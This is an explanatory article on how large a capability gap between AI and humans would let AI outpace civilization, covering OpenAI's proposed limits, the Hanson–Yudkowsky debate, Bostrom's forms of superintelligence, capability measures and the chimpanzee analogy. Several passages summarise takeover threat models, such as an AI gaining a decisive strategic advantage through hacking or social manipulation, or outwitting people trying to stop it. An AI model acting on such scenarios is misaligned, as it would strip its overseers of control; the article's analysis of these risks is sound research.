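# How large a capability gap between AI and humans would allow AI to outpace human civilization

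## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence would outpace human civilization if it advanced science and technology faster than civilization does, whether or not it also gained control over people. Those who expect this disagree about how large the capability gap would have to be. This gap is the difference between what an AI system, or a population of them, can do and what a given person or group can do. Proposed answers range from a modest edge over a single expert to a lead over all of humanity combined, and some people think no edge in intelligence would be enough by itself.

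For most of its history, mainly philosophers, economists and bloggers discussed this question. It became a question of industry policy on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in practically every intellectual domain) becomes relative to people. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, set out its two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes a threshold. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure.

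The stated reason applies even if developers succeed in building perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are the ones they intended. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want all laboratories to follow the same rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI reports that it paused training of its most capable models in September and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

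Altman and Brockman's proposal gives no number for the first limit and does not say who would check that laboratories keep to it. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Anyone setting a number would need to estimate how large a gap becomes dangerous and decide whether "relative to people" means the developers watching the model, the best scientists, or everyone together.

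### Progress, lead and power

People often use "outpace" to mean more than faster progress. They may also mean a lasting lead in technology or the power to win a conflict, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

Faster progress need not produce a lasting lead. The economist Robin Hanson made this point with historical cases in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The form of life shared by all living things on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry were also enormous innovations, but the differences between winners and losers were much smaller. Hanson attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily, which let competitors see what worked and copy it. If an AI made discoveries at ten times the human rate but its methods and results leaked, it might mostly speed up everybody else.

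A lasting lead does not necessarily bring the power to win. An AI could stay ten years ahead of every human laboratory in mathematics and drug design, and an owner who controls its electricity could still switch it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes such a lead from the power to win in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or power large enough to achieve complete domination. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a page from an online reading group on the book, technology research is one of several abilities he lists that would help an AI take control, along with strategizing, social manipulation and hacking.

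An AI could also gain power without a general lead over humans. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that an AI is dangerous once it is superior to humans in a few strategic domains. A participant in the same reading group, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, suggested that one critical area, such as warfare or financial trading, could be enough if the AI could also outwit the people trying to stop it. If that is right, an AI could threaten civilization even if it were mediocre at science.

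### The human comparator

Writers differ on whether to measure the capability gap by comparing AI with a typical person, the best expert in a field, or human civilization with its institutions and tools.

The choice of comparator matters because an AI can be far ahead of one of the three and still behind another. No single person can make a modern computer chip, because the knowledge is spread across thousands of specialists, their suppliers and their machines. A single copy of an AI that beats the best expert at each task would still be one worker among millions of researchers, and its effect on the overall pace of progress depends on how many copies run and how fast. An AI that exceeds the combined abilities of civilization has outpaced it more or less by definition.

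Yampolskiy gives an example of this. He imagines combining the specialised AI systems of 2020, which could already translate between hundreds of languages and win most games, into a single agent. He argues that this agent would outperform any individual human on average across all possible problems, though it might still fall short of all humans considered as one agent. This result depends heavily on the average, which includes a vast number of problems that nobody needs to solve, so an AI could score higher without being much use in a laboratory. Even so, the distinction between outperforming any one person and outperforming all people together still holds.

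Bostrom uses the comparators to mark stages in how machine intelligence might grow. In the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, the AI first passes human level, then reaches what he calls the crossover, where most of the inputs to its further improvement come from the AI itself. Later a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilization, and after that comes "strong superintelligence". He also uses civilization as the bar for an AI's "superpowers". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an ability counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world.

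The human side of the comparison can also change. AI tools extend what people can do, so a civilization full of them is harder to outpace than the civilization of 2014. OpenAI's proposal allows for this, since its limits may rise with human abilities. According to *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026), OpenAI went further in an earlier policy report, describing superintelligence as able to outperform the smartest humans even when AI assists them.

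Some definitions of superintelligence already include outpacing civilization. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. If "humans" here means humanity as a whole, a system that fits the definition has already outpaced civilization and could probably defeat it. That leaves open how much better at thinking an AI must be to fit the definition.

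### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

"Better at thinking" is itself ambiguous, and Bostrom's book divides it into three.

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Adding members or organizing them better would improve it. Present-day humanity can do far more than any one person, but it does not qualify, because a collective superintelligence must greatly outperform the collectives that already exist.

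A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. It can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, roughly as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's page on this part of the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to ways of improving at baking: one can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. It also compares speed with numbers. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. More workers help when a task splits into parts that can be done at once, but they also have to communicate with each other, which a single fast mind does not. The page concludes that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective could, at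 least as well. The one possible exception it gives is that groups often bring together people with varied knowledge and approaches, though it adds that a single fast system could try those approaches in turn.

An advantage in quality may let AI solve more problems than either of the others would. In a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, Bostrom describes problems with many complex interdependencies and no independently verifiable solution steps. A loosely integrated collective could not solve such a problem piecemeal. It might require concepts too deep or too complicated for present-day humans to discover or use. Bostrom suggests that some scientific breakthroughs and some strategic thinking could be like this, but he admits that we cannot clearly see which problems are. How much an advantage in quality matters depends largely on how many important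 problems are like this.

Bostrom adds that each form could eventually be used to create the others. Fast minds could use their extra time to design better minds, and a large, well-organized group could design them too. He therefore says all three have the same "indirect reach", although they differ in what they can do directly. So an AI no cleverer than a human expert might still get very far ahead of human civilization, first through speed and numbers and later through quality.

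### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good gave the question its first well-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good's definition compares the machine with individuals. But laboratories and whole industries were already building computers in 1965, and a machine that is better than any single designer is not necessarily better than all designers working together with their factories and suppliers.

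Much of the debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, was about that further argument. It took place on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) outlines it, an AI that surpasses humans in general intelligence, including at building AIs, quickly builds a smarter one, which builds a still smarter one, and so on, until within weeks or even hours the result can take over the world. Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting many people to invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology a starting point for the next.

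Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He then gave a similar real case, that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could be such tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson attributed this failure to a lack of small insights rather than of some key insight about computers. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users, and a small team cannot supply them however far ahead it starts.

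Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals, including information leaks, and added some of his own. The important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. He thought recursivity, together with the way earlier wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Better office software did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, but an AI that improves AI changes the system doing the work. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. They also disagreed about which precedents to use. Yudkowsky wanted to compare AI with the arrival of animal brains and human brains, and thought farming set too low a standard.

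Bostrom was closer to Yudkowsky on this point. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009), which shares its title with the later book, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains and calls brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. The book adds that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", having filled the niche because they got there first. If so, intelligence far above ours may be possible, and even a small step up might bring large benefits. Bostrom did not quantify the step. One reader, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, complained that the case was too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, and asked on what scale the AI's power to improve itself would grow and where the crossover would lie.

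Four answers have come out of these arguments:

- A small gap in quality suffices, because an AI that thinks somewhat better than the best humans would pull away from them much as humans pulled away from chimpanzees.
- Only a gap over the whole of civilization counts, since what people can do rests on shared knowledge, tools and institutions far more than on any one brain.
- No gap in quality is needed, provided that AIs of roughly human ability are numerous and fast enough.
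- No gap suffices for as long as experiments, construction and other work that intelligence barely speeds up set the pace.

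## Ways to measure how far AI is ahead of people

All four answers are about the size of a gap, so they need a unit of measurement. No existing test gives a fixed meaning to phrases writers often use, such as "twice as intelligent" or "a thousand times smarter". OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, mainly compares models with one another. Other measures compare AI with people, but each covers only certain tasks and uses only one person or group for comparison.

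### Why "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning

The psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), classified scales by the arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, such as the finishing places in a race, which don't show how far the second runner finished behind the first. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary. 20 degrees Celsius is therefore not twice as hot as 10, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a zero that means "none", so one length, duration or sum of money can be twice another.

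Test designers set the population's average IQ score at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A person who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people of the same age. IQ is not a ratio scale because no score represents an absence of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. It may not be an interval scale either. Designers convert ranks into points to make the scores form a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 may not represent the same difference in ability as the step from 130 to 145.

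IQ also stops being a useful measure above the human range. On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 80 billion, roughly ten times the number of people now alive, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level. In his book, Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 to illustrate that we could not infer from such a score what the AI could do.

Measurements in hours, dollars or games won are easier to interpret. For example, "twice as fast" has a definite meaning, but it describes how long a task takes, not the intelligence used to do it.

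### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess that depends only on players' results against each other. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A 200-point gap leaves the weaker player with about 24%, a 400-point gap with 9%, and a 700-point gap with about 1.7%. At 700 points, the weaker player would collect fewer than two points in a hundred games, perhaps from three or four draws.

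Every 400 points of difference in Elo rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. If Anna is rated 400 points above Ben, and Ben 400 points above Carla, the formula gives odds of 100 to 1 in Anna's favor when she plays Carla. To the extent that real results fit the formula, Elo is an interval scale, meaning that a given gap in points implies the same odds anywhere on the scale. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so a player rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500.

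Elo directly measures how often one side beats the other, which is useful for thinking about conflict. But a rating applies only to one game and one pool of players, and the possible gap depends on how much the game rewards skill. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would have no lead over a careful child. Chess rewards skill far more, and the best programs are hundreds of points above the best people. Nobody knows how much war or negotiation rewards extra intelligence, so nobody can convert a lead in chess into a lead in either. Opponents in a war or negotiation can also refuse to take part or change the rules.

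Some chatbot leaderboards use similar ratings, based on which of two answers people prefer. These ratings compare only models, so they measure gaps between AIs and not between AI and people.

### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks and fits a curve for its probability of success:

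p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b measures how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The curve has the same form as Elo's, with tasks as the agent's opponents and longer tasks as stronger ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a skilled person new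 to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the horizon measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes for the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the test tasks. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

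Long tasks are hard to measure partly because few people will spend days on a test task. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the others. Statistical choices also matter more as models near the limit of the test. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

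The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

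Hours form a ratio scale, but an agent with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as able. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in ability, a steady doubling time does not show that ability has grown at a steady rate.

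METR's most recent update, published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

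METR now assesses the strongest models partly by ranking them against other models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results someone can check. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the chart greatly overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on real tasks inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore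 be about 12 minutes.

These ratios compare company data with an extrapolation, not with horizons METR measured. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and a few of those would sharply lower any 80% horizon. OpenAI's agents do much better by a looser standard. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. Much of the difference therefore seems to be about reliability. An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful where its work is easy to check, but it cannot replace a colleague whose work nobody checks.

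Even with better tests, a time horizon works only for tasks that people can do, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It can show AI catching up with experts, but it becomes least informative when AI starts to pull ahead, because if an AI solved a problem that no person had solved, there would be no human time for comparison.

### Efficiency against experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with human experts on a scale that extends above human level. It tests one part of research skill, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. In each of eight tasks modelled on AI research, the person or model describes experiments in words. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, for at most 40 hours of chip time. Because everyone uses the same AI coder, differences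 in programming skill should not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

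Chip time has a true zero, so "2.3 times as efficient" has a definite meaning. But the same runs produce a different multiple when the measure is the quality of the final result. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, a model matches the expert's final score in half the time, for a compute multiplier of 2, then goes on to finish with a score 1.5 times the expert's, measured from a naive first attempt. They call this ratio of final scores the performance multiplier. It has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So AI's ability doubles in three months when measured by the time needed, but in more than a year when measured by the quality of the result.

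Measuring cost would give a different gap. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with a human expert cost $9,123, mostly because of the expert's salary. The AI's advantage would be much larger for a laboratory short of money than for one short of chips, which would care more about the compute multiplier.

These experiments are also easier than most research because the researcher is given a problem and gets quick, reliable feedback from a scoring program. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 official AI submissions they classified or in the experts'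 submissions, so these tasks provide little evidence about who would be better at inventing something.

### The distance between good and excellent professionals

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines superintelligence using the gaps in ability between people. In its AI Futures Model of December 2025, an AI dominates top human experts if it is at least as good as they are at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligent AI's lead over the best humans must be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines a superintelligent AI researcher in the same way, using the gap between the median and the best researcher at a leading AI company.

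This definition has the advantage that people already have some sense of the unit, because anyone who has worked in a profession has seen the difference between an ordinary member and an outstanding one. The definition also adjusts to the field, so where the best professionals are barely better than the median, AI needs only a small lead over them to meet it.

But "twice the distance" can only be measured on a scale, such as chess ratings. Suppose the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850, which is close to the real figures for grandmasters. The distance is 350 points, so a superintelligent player would need to be rated 700 points above the best player, who could expect to score about 1.7% of the points against it.

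Research has no such rating. Suppose that the best researcher produces three times as much as the median one, and that a superintelligence must be twice as far above the best as the best is above the median. If distance means the difference in output, the best researcher is above the median by twice the median's output. The superintelligence must then exceed the best by four times the median's output, which puts it at seven times the median. If distance means a ratio, the best researcher is a factor of three above the median, and the superintelligence must be two such factors above the best, at 27 times the median. The two results differ almost fourfold, and the verbal definition does not specify which meaning of distance applies.

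Forecasts using this definition are also sensitive to how fast AI research skill improves. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that skills TasteVal does not test, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

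Other writers set the threshold by how many people AI could replace. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several such thresholds, including one from Davidson and Houlden (2025). Theirs requires no lead in quality over human researchers, and is met if an AI company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast.

### Uneven ability

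So far, each measure has covered a limited range of tasks. Combining them into a single gap is problematic because AI's strengths do not match people's. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the time horizon measure to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

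Training may explain some of this. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm, according to Newsroom America's account of METR's update.

An AI's ability is uneven even within AI research. In TasteVal, a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied how coding agents speed up the company's research. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

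An AI that is better than a person at everything is plainly ahead. Otherwise, the overall gap depends on how one combines the AI's results on different skills. Suppose an AI is ten times as good as an expert at mathematics and half as good at deciding which experiments to run. The ordinary average of 10 and 0.5 is 5.25, and the geometric average, the kind that TasteVal uses across tasks, is about 2.2. If the work needs both skills and the weaker one limits the pace, the relevant figure is 0.5, which puts the AI behind the expert.

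Composite indexes involve such a choice too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, including the two models with the highest scores on the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so a model can have the highest score on such an index and still not be good enough for an ordinary job.

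The right way to combine abilities depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI that is excellent at mathematics but poor at running laboratories might transform cryptography while doing little for biology. A few strategic abilities might be enough for taking power, as Yampolskiy argued.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity at all

Some critics say the problem is more basic than finding a good average, because intelligence is not one thing. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists about 70 definitions from psychologists, AI researchers and others. Some emphasise learning, some abstract reasoning and some adapting to surroundings. An AI could be ahead of people by one definition and behind by another.

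Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought that most of the definitions had a common core, which they summarised as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

intelligence of agent A = sum over all environments E of 2^(−K(E)) × V(A, E)

V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula gives every agent a single number, which suggests that intelligence could be a quantity. Nobody can calculate this number exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Like Yampolskiy's average over all possible problems, the sum also includes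 countless environments that nobody cares about.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, objects to treating skill as intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that developers can make a system skilled at almost any known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program that beats every human cannot use its skill to learn to drive. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills, always relative to some range of tasks. By this standard, an AI could beat experts on every existing test and still be less intelligent than a child if it had needed thousands of lifetimes of examples to learn.

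One reply is that the arguments about AI overtaking people depend only on AI's ability to produce certain outcomes, such as designing a better chip, finding a drug or winning a conflict, and not on a general quantity called intelligence. If an AI does these things far better than people, it does not matter whether it learned efficiently or whether psychologists would call it intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a version of this reply in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that it is enough for an intelligence explosion if some ability helps a system create successors with more of that ability, and if gains in it bring gains in other abilities we care about.

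This reply addresses the problem of definition, but Chalmers's second condition is a factual claim that needs evidence. An AI that gets better at AI research might also get better at biology, persuasion and strategy, or it might improve mainly at work that computers can check. METR found rapid gains on checkable tasks and weaker results on judgment, which is some reason to doubt that all these abilities rise at the same rate. Chollet's distinction is also relevant because new research often involves problems for which no training examples exist, so an AI whose skills depend on huge numbers of examples may do worse there than its test results suggest.

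## The argument from chimpanzees and humans

The claim that a small gap in quality would be enough draws most of its support from biology. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet people decide whether wild chimpanzees keep their forests, and chimpanzees decide nothing about people. Writers usually make the argument in a sentence or two. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly.
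2. Humans nevertheless control the fate of chimpanzees.
3. The difference in cognitive ability explains this control.
4. AI could exceed humans by a comparable difference.
5. Therefore, a modest gap could be enough for AI to control the fate of humans.

The comparison with animals is older than computers. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, cites Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which opponents of machinery warn that people will become to machines what animals are to people. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the modern version the "gorilla problem", which is the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside substantially more intelligent machines. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that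 which we deign to allow".

Bostrom emphasizes how small the difference is. His book *Superintelligence* attributes language, technology and complex social organization to a "modest advantage in general intelligence" that compounded over generations. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 symbols. (Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are.) He said that "relatively minor changes" separate the two brains, and that any further change to whatever does the thinking could therefore have enormous consequences.

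Yudkowsky often uses the comparison to test other people's arguments. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to an essay from the same year in which Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky asked whether the essay's claims would also rule out humans. Chollet had written that a mind's environment always limits its intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered the first claim much as he answered several others, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." He objected to the second that, by the same reasoning, the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that no human can walk on the Moon.

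One example is enough to refute the claim that more intelligence can never bring much more power. Predicting what AI will do is harder, because it requires a rule that holds beyond humans and chimpanzees.

MIRI's longer statement of its position, *The Problem*, hardly relies on the comparison. Bensinger and colleagues rest their case mainly on the speed of computers and the shortcomings of human brains, and they list overreliance on analogies among the common errors in thinking about AI. They do, however, liken a superintelligence to "a new intelligent species that is indifferent to human life".

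### How similar the brains are

Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) turned four human brains into uniform suspensions of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples. They estimated that a human brain has 86 billion neurons on average, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in language and planning. A primate brain of that size would be expected to have roughly 86 billion neurons, so by this measure the human brain is an enlarged primate brain. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) counted 3.7 billion neurons in one half of a chimpanzee's cortex, or about 7.4 billion in total if the other half is the same. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has only a little over twice as many cortical neurons.

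The two lineages also separated fairly recently. Kumar and colleagues (2005) used DNA to date the split to between five and seven million years ago. Langergraber and colleagues (2012), who measured how old wild apes are when they have young, put it at least seven or eight million years ago. Bostrom's figure of 250,000 generations since the last common ancestor fits a split about six million years ago. He argues that this is too few generations for evolution to have built complicated new machinery. There was still time for many small changes. The consortium that sequenced the chimpanzee genome in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences between it and the human genome, though most of them probably have no effect.

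Brain size alone cannot explain the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the ratio of brain sizes at about four but thinks it tells us very little, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an ape's brain were enough to produce a human mind, it would probably have happened much sooner, so most of the difference must lie in how the brain works. Evidence from other species supports this view. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* points out that parrots and ravens are clever despite their small brains. Neanderthals died out even though their brains measured up to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,250 for modern humans, according to *Evolution of human intelligence*.

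Yudkowsky does think that the growth of human ancestors' brains is evidence about the value of intelligence. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking would bring no benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how brains worked made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that additional thinking continued to be useful.

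He also points out that the step to humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware. But he accepts that the record shows the direction of these returns and very little about their size. The returns are also measured in surviving offspring, and may differ greatly from returns in science or war. For instance, the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.

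### What "modest" means

The biology supports calling the difference in design modest. The brains have the same main parts, one is a few times larger, and evolution produced the changes in a few million years. But small differences in design can have large effects. A 3.1-metre ladder is 7% longer than a 2.9-metre one, but only the longer one reaches the top of a three-metre wall. The gap in physics ability between Kanzi and Witten is very large.

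The conclusion could therefore mean two things. The first is that a small change in an AI's design might produce a very large capability gap. The comparison with chimpanzees is evidence for this, and if it is true, developers could create a dangerous gap without expecting to. The second is that a small lead in ability would be enough for an AI to control humans. The comparison doesn't support this, because humans have an enormous lead over chimpanzees in the abilities that matter for technology. Someone who argues from "the brains are nearly the same" to "an AI slightly better than our best scientists would control us" has switched from the first meaning to the second.

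### Chimpanzees and leopards

Humans and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks at other pairs and finds no general rule that the more intelligent animal dominates. Lions and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, which live alongside them and do not reshape the landscape to suit themselves. Christophe Boesch (1991) found that leopards were a major cause of death among chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast.

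Neuron counts strengthen this objection. Jardim-Messeder, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2017) estimated that a lion has about half a billion neurons in its cortex. A chimpanzee has more than ten times as many, and a human has a little over twice as many as a chimpanzee. Yet humans have almost complete control over chimpanzees, while chimpanzees have none over lions. Neuron count is a crude measure of intelligence, but this evidence suggests that the size of a gap predicts dominance poorly.

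The post suggests that a qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals, and that species on the cleverer side of it win. The most popular candidate among commenters was cumulative culture, the ability to inherit and improve knowledge over many generations. Another was weapons, on the view that a large brain is mostly a burden until it can produce something better than teeth and claws, and then suddenly becomes very valuable. If either is right, a small capability gap that spans such a divide could matter far more than a large one that doesn't.

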